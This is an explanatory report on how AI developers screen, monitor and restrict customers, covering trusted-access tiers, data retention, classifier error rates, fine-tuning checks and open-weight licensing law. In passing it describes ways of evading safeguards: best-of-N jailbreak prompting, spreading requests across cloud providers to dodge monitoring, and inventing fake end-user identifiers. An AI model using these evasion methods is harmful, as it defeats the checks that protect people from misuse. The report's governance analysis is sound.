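Defense Access relies heavily on the applicant's word. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying needs a photo ID. The organisation attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the codes that identify its software to Anthropic, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it must use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using long-lived keys.

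Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence that Anthropic can check. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without a credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and produce a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. The one-year rule could exclude a newer firm with excellent testers, though that firm could still seek Defense Access. Meeting these criteria does not guarantee approval.

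An October version of the programme's page lists five factors behind Anthropic's refusals. Anthropic considers whether the organisation's main work is defensive, whether it can confirm the organisation's identity, and how demanding the requested tier is. It also considers the legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An ordinary security company could therefore be refused because of its clients or its country, even if it has done nothing wrong. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government, so the government has a part in deciding who gets the least restricted tier.

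Refused applicants keep access to the generally available models and can apply again after seven days. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier than they requested get the lower tier while they wait. Approval lifts only some of the cyber safeguards, and extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data remain banned at every tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

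The programme also restricts resale. Approval covers a company's work on its own systems, and the company needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to clients. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the company's staff operate Claude and clients see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In October it was not yet reviewing products, but it has since begun to consider defensive ones whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It does not yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model. A company that serves clients without separate approval can lose its place in the programme.

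Biologists have a parallel scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It gives them Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while Anthropic's other safeguards stay in place. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of American organisations had access, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more, in the US and abroad. By then, Project Glasswing, its earlier scheme for cyber defenders, had added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. In its announcements, Anthropic calls participants in the biology scheme vetted professionals and organisations but doesn't list the evidence they must give.

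Verification can also bring a lower price. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discounted team plan for labs whose principal investigator, or someone equivalent, proves they hold a post at an academic or nonprofit research institution. That check determines eligibility for the discount and doesn't lift any safeguards.

### OpenAI's trusted-access schemes

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it set out to expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI has since offered several levels of access.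 Its *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* recommends the ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most defensive teams, though OpenAI also has a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, verified users still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to defensive security teams, preferring those with a record of fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

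OpenAI asks more of biologists than of security researchers. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf, and to have a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Independent biologists therefore have no obvious way to get access, whereas independent security researchers can verify as individuals. Approved work includes vaccine development, genomics, public health and supervised teaching. The scheme covers OpenAI's mainline models, and organisations apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model.

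In return for access under its biology terms, OpenAI asks customers for controls against misuse by insiders, including a named person who oversees access. The customer must report any suspected unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms within 24 hours. A false statement on the form, or a failure to report a change, is a material breach of the customer's whole agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may end access without a refund, in its sole discretion. The customer must also cover third-party claims that arise when someone uses its credentials in violation of the terms, so a university could owe a great deal because of one careless laboratory.

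OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards applied to people outside these schemes can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. The program is open to select institutions with service agreements.

### Screening before access or punishment after it

How well punishment works depends on the harm. If a marketing agency uses a model to run fake accounts, the damage builds up over weeks, and the developer can stop it partway through. But a working attack on a power grid can do its damage all at once, and closing the account achieves very little after the model has written the code. So it makes sense that both developers give a tenant-screening startup access without reviewing it first and reserve their closest checks for cybersecurity and biology.

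Even within cybersecurity, developers have differed on how many people to approve. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what its models can do to verifying who uses them, and contrasted this with Anthropic's approach. The difference has since narrowed. Anthropic now takes applications from individual bug hunters and aims to answer them within two days, although it still admits few people to the higher tiers, and does so slowly.

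Screening also makes bans more effective. Anthropic forbids banned customers from returning through another account, but someone who can sign up under an invented name can easily get around that rule. A company that has handed over its registration number and its administrator's identity can't evade a ban as easily, and it has a business reputation to lose. Bans without screening would therefore be weakest against the most determined offenders.

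Screening mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Penetration testers wait more than two weeks for a decision, a delay that attackers don't face, and new firms can't qualify until they are older. Developers can reduce this burden by making their ordinary safeguards more accurate, since customers who are never wrongly blocked have no reason to apply.

Proof of identity also does not show how a person will behave. An employee of an approved firm may misuse the model, or a thief may steal the firm's login. Anthropic's seat limits and OpenAI's 24-hour reporting rule address that risk, but its frequency is hard to judge. Anthropic publishes review times and user limits for its programme, but not how many applicants it has refused or how many verified customers it has later removed. Without those numbers, the argument for screening depends on reasoning about the worst harms, which is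 persuasive for exploits and pathogens but much weaker for ordinary products.

Verified customers also agree to closer monitoring than most. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and its cyber programme normally requires customers to allow human review of what the automated systems flag. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support such reviews, so most customers there can't join the programme. Anthropic is introducing an alternative for large customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer's own staff would carry out any human review.

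## How do developers find out that a customer is breaking the rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic let most businesses start building without asking what they intend to build. They check whether a business is following the rules mainly by examining the requests it sends. How much of this data they can examine depends on the contract, the model and who runs the servers.

### One request, there and back

Suppose the tenant-screening startup buys Claude directly from Anthropic instead of through Amazon Bedrock. A landlord uploads a rental application and asks for a recommendation. The startup's software adds instructions, attaches the pay slips and references, and sends everything to Anthropic with the API key that identifies the startup's account. Safeguard classifiers (models that read prompts or outputs and flag or block suspected violations) check the text as Claude works. The startup's software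 then receives the recommendation and shows it to the landlord.

| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The application and the recommendation | The startup's instructions to Claude |
| Startup | The whole exchange, which landlord sent it, and what the landlord did next in the tool | How Anthropic's classifiers scored it, unless Anthropic blocks the request or sends a warning |
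| Anthropic | The prompt, the output and the startup's account | Which landlord sent it, and what happened to the recommendation afterwards |
| Applicant | The landlord's decision | Almost everything else |

Anthropic can therefore read the pay slips but can't see whether the startup follows most of its rules on housing. A classifier can detect that Claude is ranking people who want a flat, but not whether an experienced person reviewed the ranking or whether the rejected applicants learned that AI was involved, because both happen after the text has left Anthropic's servers. To find out, Anthropic would have to ask the startup or hear from someone who knew. Monitoring works much better for violations that appear in the text itself, such as a request for malware.

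### Blocking now and reviewing later

Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that the company has either fine-tuned for the job or given instructions. Each one checks for a particular kind of violation, and several can run at once during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). If a user repeatedly breaks the rules, Anthropic may temporarily make the filters more sensitive for that user.

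A model's answer normally appears on the screen a few words at a time, but OpenAI may hold back the whole answer from a user it finds suspicious while it runs extra checks. If the answer fails them, the user doesn't receive it. OpenAI also sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, currently focusing on biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it keeps sending them past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model.

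Developers cannot detect some misuse from any single request. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from a defender, but together they may point to an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes another pattern, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

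Developers therefore also examine traffic after the model has answered. Reviewing it later lets them connect requests across days and accounts, but they can't take back an answer the user already has. Later review also requires someone to store the text.

### Known images and new ones

To detect sexual images of children, developers use software that compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image, called a hash, with the fingerprints of abuse images that child-protection organisations have already identified. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that perceptual hashes can still match after someone has resized or compressed a picture. Hashes can't identify a new image, because its fingerprint isn't on any list, so developers also run classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse.

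In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Hash matches led to 12,614 of them, about 84%, and the classifier for new images led to 2,018. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 reports for the same months but doesn't divide them by method. The two companies have different numbers of users and handle different numbers of images, so the totals don't show that OpenAI detects a larger share of the abuse on its services.

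Anthropic runs hash matching on its own products, but a deployer whose users upload pictures still needs its own checks. OpenAI warns that its general moderation tool cannot replace those checks, because the tool's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

### How long developers keep the text

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. They may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic's policy for ordinary models is less clear. *How long do you store my organization's data?* commits the company to deleting API text within 30 days, while *API and data retention* describes a default of keeping no conversation content. Anthropic could be deleting most text much sooner, but a deployer can safely rely only on the 30-day limit.

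If a classifier flags text as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier's score for seven. A customer may therefore have a bad score on file for up to five years after the text is deleted, and Anthropic could no longer check whether the score was right.

Some businesses negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store prompts or outputs after answering. Both companies require approval for it. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' content out of the monitoring logs but lets them use features that need storage. Customers on either arrangement must make sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

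Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged text for up to two years. Some of its features, including batch processing and code execution, store data even for zero-retention customers, and its API doesn't block those customers from using them. A developer at the startup could therefore switch one on without realising that the arrangement doesn't cover it. OpenAI keeps any image that its software flags as possible child abuse material so that a person can review it.

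Classifiers also check requests from zero-retention customers, because a classifier can read a request while the model is processing it. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company applies extra blocking to individual requests from these customers that look suspicious.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. A customer with zero retention can turn on storage for one workspace, use Fable there and keep zero retention for its other work. Anthropic has also offered some customers a temporary exemption for their internal applications.

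OpenAI took the opposite position in public, announcing in August that it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models, as Axios reported. Its current documentation, however, lets it withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after giving written notice. It may then store the customer's content in encrypted logs that people read only if the law requires it. It may instead let staff read whatever its classifiers flag if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The two companies' policies are therefore closer than they appeared in August, since Anthropic can also grant exemptions from its rule of keeping the text its strongest models process.

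Human reviewers normally see only a small part of what developers store. By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations. When automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Microsoft, which monitors the OpenAI models it sells on its own cloud, lets authorised employees open flagged requests individually with a manager's approval. For models in the European Economic Area, it uses reviewers based there.

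### One end user or the whole deployer

If a developer can see only the startup's account, it can act only against the startup, even if a single landlord broke the rules. OpenAI therefore invites deployers to attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, usually a hash of an email address or account name, which lets OpenAI recognise the same person across requests without learning who they are.

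Deployers don't have to send OpenAI identifiers for their users, but if they haven't and its systems detect suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may suspend access for the whole organisation. With identifiers, it may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Such a suspension is temporary, and a customer that can't wait the seven days can contact support.

OpenAI acts more harshly when it believes with high confidence that a user has broken its policies, which at present mostly concerns biology and chemistry. It blocks the user's identifier from its models and says it can't currently unblock it. If it wrongly blocks a chemistry student on a tutoring site, the site can't easily help by giving the student a new identifier, since OpenAI expects deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

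Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also leaves deployers to decide whether to send hashed IDs. It advises them to store an ID with every request, restrict what users can ask, and warn or suspend repeat offenders. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a more detailed record, which Anthropic added later. A profile can represent an individual end user or a company to which the deployer resells access. The deployer can attach the profile to each request, which lets Anthropic tell a reseller's customers apart. Anthropic doesn't verify the details the deployer enters.

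Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how customers of its gateway can send OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta an identifier for each end user, so that action against one person doesn't affect the rest. But all these systems depend on the deployer being honest. A deployer running a fraud could invent a thousand users and spread its requests among them.

### Complaints and investigations

People outside the company can also report violations. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company reviews reports from users and others and, where appropriate, tells them whether it took action. A rejected tenant could report the startup, but may not know where to write, because the notice that Anthropic requires need not name the model or its developer. Complaints are therefore least effective at exposing violations of the rules on review and notice, which monitoring can't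 check either.

Threat-intelligence teams look for organised groups and their methods. In February 2026, Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* reported that OpenAI had closed accounts that it traced to romance scams, Chinese law enforcement and influence campaigns, one of which aimed to discredit Japan's first woman prime minister. The people behind several of the accounts posed as a dating agency, law firms or American officials, and also used other tools, such as social media accounts. A classifier checking a single request might have missed the fraud, because a letter written for a fake lawyer can look the same as one written for a real lawyer. The cases involved ChatGPT, so they don't show much about how often OpenAI catches businesses that break its rules while building on its API.

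Sometimes the deployer is a victim. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has found involved business customers' stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. If a thief copied the startup's API key and used it to attack a hospital, the requests would appear to come from the startup.

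### When a cloud company runs the model

The same model can have different watchers depending on where the startup buys it.

| Model and route | Who monitors | What they keep | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | All traffic, for up to 30 days | None of the retained text |
| OpenAI's proprietary models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | None of the retained text |
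| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Suspicious samples, for human review | No prompts or outputs |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | All traffic to covered models, for 30 days | Anthropic processes the data itself |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google and Anthropic | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Customers must enable sharing with Anthropic |

*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS uses automated systems on Bedrock to look for violations of its own terms and the model developers'. AWS staff carry out any human review of flagged Fable traffic. AWS may email a customer to ask how it is using a model, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. It also checks images for child abuse material and may report them itself. AWS promises not to share the retained text with the developer, but its documentation doesn't make clear whether it tells Anthropic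 which accounts it has flagged.

On Foundry, its AI service, Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models itself, and OpenAI can't see customers' prompts. For Claude, however, Microsoft describes Anthropic as the company that operates the model and processes the data, although the processing takes place in Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's staff can review content that safeguards flag. InfoQ (2026) quotes an anonymous practitioner on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of where its data may go. That concern is consistent with the documentation.

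Google's rules for Claude are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's documentation. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs, and customers must allow Google to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic. Anthropic's documentation says retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs inside Google's cloud, but neither company describes it that way.

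Monitoring can also depend on the customer's contract. For most of its own Gemini models, Google may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days and have employees read them. Customers that have signed a master agreement with Google Cloud are exempt by default, but startups on the standard online terms are not. Google may therefore watch small businesses more closely than those with enough bargaining power to negotiate.

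A careful attacker could exploit split monitoring. If they sent a third of their requests through Bedrock, a third through Foundry and a third directly to Anthropic, no company would see the full pattern unless the companies shared information. Developers argue that they need to see many requests together, and that argument applies equally to requests spread across clouds.

### Why most flagged customers may be innocent

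Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the customers it flags, because violators are rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 break the rules, and its detector catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. The detector would flag 990 violators and 4,995 customers who had broken no rules, so about 83% of the flagged customers would be innocent.

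The detector catches 990 of the 1,000 violators. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 innocent customers, which is 4,995. Only about 17% of the 5,985 flagged customers are therefore violators. If the developer automatically banned everyone it flagged, it would cut off about five innocent businesses for every guilty one.

A second check helps greatly if it is independent, meaning that a mistake by the first detector about a customer does not make the second check more likely to be wrong about that customer. The table shows what would happen to the 5,985 flagged customers under different second checks.

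| Second check | Violators still flagged | Innocent customers still flagged | Share who are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |
| Independent and equally accurate | 980 | 25 | 98% |
| Independent but weaker: confirms 90% of violators and 5% of innocent customers | 891 | 250 | 78% |
| Equally good at confirming violators, but repeats half of the first detector's false alarms | 980 | 2,498 | 28% |

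The last row matters most for developers. A second classifier trained on similar examples may wrongly flag the same harmless phrases as the first, and so may a hurried reviewer who sees only the flagged passage and its label. A weaker check that brings new information, such as a phone call to the customer, can be more useful than a stronger one that repeats the first.

The share also depends on how common violations are. If 10,000 of the million customers broke the rules instead of 1,000, two thirds of the customers flagged by the same detector would be violators. A carefully vetted group of customers should contain a smaller proportion of violators, so more of the flags in that group will be false.

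Real systems judge individual requests as well as customers. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless requests, a startup that sent 1,000 of them would get about five false flags on average and would almost certainly get at least one. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to wait for repeated high-risk requests before it cuts off an organisation. But repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem, because a customer whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as a publisher of toxicology textbooks, will set off the same classifier repeatedly.

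The calculation is useful only with real error rates, which the developers' general documentation doesn't give. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says that its features produce both false alarms and misses, but not how often. OpenAI says its cybersecurity checks may occasionally flag legitimate research and expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans out of 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, but these figures don't give an error rate because they leave out everyone who never appealed.

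### Whose eyes on confidential data?

Monitoring means that a developer, or software it controls, reads material that a deployer may have promised to keep private. For the tenant-screening startup, that includes the bank details and references of applicants who have no contract with Anthropic. Law firms and hospitals have even stricter duties to keep information private. The objection is partly to staff reading the text and partly to the existence of a copy, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

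*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that even if employees can't see the data, the company's systems still can, because software has to read text to scan it. The article also objects that the companies decide for themselves what counts as unsafe, and that neither had published an independent audit of its design. It recalls that the court in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero-retention customers, because it had never held their data.

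Because of these worries, many businesses declined to use Fable 5 after Anthropic imposed retention, according to the article, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

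Both developers have since tried to detect misuse without holding customers' logs themselves. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer keeps the logs and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials, and send any warnings to the customer. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

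OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related interactions in storage the customer controls and send OpenAI only a limited signal, such as the type and severity of the suspected activity. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can choose to show OpenAI the underlying text.

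These designs answer the objection about employees better than the objection about software, since the scanning program still reads everything. With Anthropic's system, the customer's own staff judge the warning. They know the business, so they can easily recognise a false alarm, and they have good reason to catch a thief or a rogue employee. But if the company itself is breaking the rules, the people who receive the warning may be the ones responsible. With OpenAI's system, the developer still decides, but it sees only a label, not the text that would show whether the label is right. An innocent customer then has to clear its name by handing over the confidential material it was trying to protect.

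## Can a developer control those who fine-tune or run the model themselves?

Some deployers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples to change its behaviour or skills. The developer's control then depends on who holds the fine-tuned model. If it stays on the developer's servers, the developer can inspect the examples, test the model and switch it off. If the deployer has downloaded the weights, the developer can rely only on the licence.

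### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Suppose the tenant-screening startup wants an OpenAI model to write recommendations in its own format. Following OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, it uploads a file of sample prompts with the answers it wants. Ten examples are enough to start a fine-tuning job, though OpenAI suggests beginning with 50. OpenAI uses the file to adjust the model's weights but doesn't give them to the startup, which instead receives a name for the new version and calls it through the API as before.

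Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, whether or not the customer intends it. Companies that host fine-tuning may therefore check the training data and the finished model. Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, scans the training file before training starts. If the scan finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer pays nothing and gets a message naming the types of harm, such as violence or self-harm. After training, Microsoft tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

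OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, advice on illicit acts, and sensitive data. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Its guide doesn't give the pass marks, so customers can't easily tell how close they came to passing.

Customers can't always predict the outcome either. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer fine-tuning a model to plan data analysis reported that a data set had passed the checks and later failed them with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this happening again. Another customer on the forum asked why OpenAI had rejected a training file that passed its public moderation tool. These isolated complaints don't show how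 often the checks go wrong.

The checks could also miss bias that the model learns from the startup's examples. If those examples came from landlords who had regularly turned away applicants with foreign names, the file might still contain only polite letters. The fine-tuned model could then pass all 13 categories and still repeat the landlords' discrimination, because the tests mainly detect harmful text, not unfair patterns across decisions. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well, so finding that bias would be up to the startup.

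OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do on 14 January for the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that date, although it normally promises at least six for generally available models.

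The startup could lose its customised model without breaking any rule, but it would keep its training examples and could train another model elsewhere. Microsoft planned to keep running fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, until the end of March 2027. Tessl, a software company, reported on its blog that Google and Anthropic still offered fine-tuning to business customers, Anthropic through Amazon Bedrock.

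### What an open-weight licence can forbid

If the startup fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own computers, nobody inspects its training file or tests the result. Developers differ widely in how many conditions they put in the licence.

Meta's licences for its Llama models include its acceptable use policy. The Llama 2 licence forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. The Llama 3.1 licence dropped that ban and required developers to start the names of derived models with "Llama". If a user breaks the terms, Meta may terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. But Meta has no technical means of deleting the user's copy or checking that the user has deleted it.

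Other developers use behavioural-use licences, which combine broad permission to copy and modify a model with a list of forbidden uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. One version, released with the image generator Stable Diffusion, forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. These licences typically contain a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same use restrictions on the recipient.

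Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use a model for any purpose if they keep the required notices, so a developer can't simply attach a usage policy to such a licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Apache 2.0 grants its rights without conditions on use, doesn't require anyone to accept it before receiving a copy, and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. These terms leave no legal room for further limits. The study found permissive licences on 307 of the top 500 models (61.4%).

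The table compares the terms of some prominent models. Developers often change licences between versions, so the terms apply only to the versions shown.

| Model | Licence | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) | Meta's own | Acceptable use policy |
| Google's Gemma 3 (2025) | Google's own | List of prohibited uses |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | Stability AI's own | Includes a ban on building other foundation models |
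| DeepSeek V3, first release (2024) | DeepSeek's own | List of prohibited uses |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | MIT | None |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Modified MIT | None, but the largest commercial products must display its name |

OpenAI's rules depend on how it releases a model. Its usage policies bind API customers, but the licence for its open-weight models forbids no particular use. The startup would have to follow Meta's policy if it built on Llama, but only the law if it built on DeepSeek R1.

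*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion went from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back. Microsoft's Phi models have open-source licences, along with guidance to be careful in high-risk settings. The paper suggests that developers think about misuse but hesitate to use clauses that no court has tested.

### How restrictions disappear

A restriction is useful only if the people who end up with the model know about it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, where programmers publish code. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers chose a permissive licence that left out restrictive clauses from the model's licence. A company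 that adopted such an application could break the model's terms without seeing them.

Publishers are careless with licences too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and other items with permissive labels from leading organisations on Hugging Face. Only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of the 133 from Meta or the 116 from Google did. These are among the easiest duties a licence can impose, so compliance with a list of forbidden uses is unlikely to be better.

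*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders to add a contract or control who can download. Meta does both on its official Llama page, where users must agree to the licence before downloading. But Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing.

### Would a court enforce the terms?

An ordinary software licence works because copying the software without permission infringes copyright. A user who breaks the licence loses that permission, and the owner can sue. The main legal doubt about open-weight licences is whether developers own a copyright they could enforce in this way.

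Henderson and Lemley doubt that American copyright protects model weights. Copyright protects human expression, but an automated training process sets the billions of numbers in a model. Developers choose the data and the method, much as a client gives instructions to an artist, but they don't choose the numbers. The weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't cover methods or procedures. McCabe (2026) similarly argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that weights are neither expressive works nor separate inventions, so they fit neither copyright nor patent law.

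Henderson and Lemley consider several ways around this problem:

- **Compiled program code:** Copyright covers it even though people can't read it. But a person wrote the original program, whereas nobody wrote the weights.
- **Training data:** A developer could claim copyright in the collection. But it usually doesn't own the individual works, and gathering much of the public internet may involve too little creative choice.
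- **Software that runs the model:** Copyright probably does protect this, but users can replace it with other software.

A developer could also argue that the weights contain copies of works it owns. But this argument would help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies for storing their works in models.

That leaves contract law, which can protect things that copyright doesn't. Supporters of this approach can cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 case in which a federal appeals court enforced a licence against a buyer who had ignored its ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings. The court reasoned that a contract binds only those who agree to it, whereas copyright restricts everyone. Several other appeals courts have followed this reasoning. Someone who clicks "agree" before downloading Llama looks much like the buyer in that case.

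Other courts have been less willing to enforce contracts against copying when the plaintiff has no copyright claim. In 2022 a New York appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was really an attempt to control copying, which only federal copyright law can govern. In 2024 a California judge applied a broader version of this reasoning against the social network X, which had sued a company for collecting X users' public posts.

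The strength of a developer's case may therefore depend on the clause. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the weakest, because they come closest to controlling copying. A ban on impersonating real people has a better chance, since it concerns what someone does with the model and protects interests that copyright doesn't cover. Meta's ban on housing discrimination would presumably also be stronger.

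Even a valid contract binds only the people who accepted it. If the startup downloaded Llama from an unofficial copy with no terms attached, Meta would struggle to show that the startup had agreed to anything. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) describes a similar uncertainty about the terms that websites use to forbid AI companies from copying their pages. Website owners enforce those terms only loosely, partly because it isn't always clear when they bind anyone. A developer also has a reason not to sue over its own terms, because winning might help websites that are suing it.

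Legislatures can avoid some of these problems. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to make licensees keep the system's ability to mark content as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The duty to revoke doesn't depend on copyright in the weights, but the developer can act only if it finds out about the removal.

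### What developers have done in practice

By the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms. They thought Stable Diffusion offered ideal test cases, because people were widely using it to make sexual images of real people without consent, which its licence forbade. San Francisco's city attorney sued website operators over such images in 2024, but under public law. Developers can also terminate licences privately, so the lack of known lawsuits doesn't prove that no developer has terminated one.

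In 2023 Meta sent GitHub copyright takedown notices against unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as copies spread and some of the people hosting them contested the notices.

More recent disputes have been about credit for a model. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, a legal information page, reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi K2.5 for a product without attribution, though nobody had sued over this by March 2026. It also reports that the Japanese company Rakuten faced a public backlash for removing DeepSeek's MIT licence file from a model it had built on DeepSeek V3. Public criticism can damage a well-known company's reputation, but it is much less of a threat to an anonymous user making abusive images.

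### Whom should governments regulate?

If licences can't control people who modify models, governments could regulate them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three ways to do this. They use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another company's model. They define modification broadly, to include building software around a model and even some ways of prompting it, so they suggest narrowing the definition before putting it into law.

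Governments could regulate the modifiers directly, for example by making them test a changed model for dangerous abilities and report incidents. But there are a great many modifiers. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when the paper appeared, many apparently modified versions of others. A rule for all modifiers would cover students and hobbyists as well as large companies. A narrower rule can target a particular harm. For example, a British bill the paper cites would make it an offence to optimise a model for producing child sexual abuse images.

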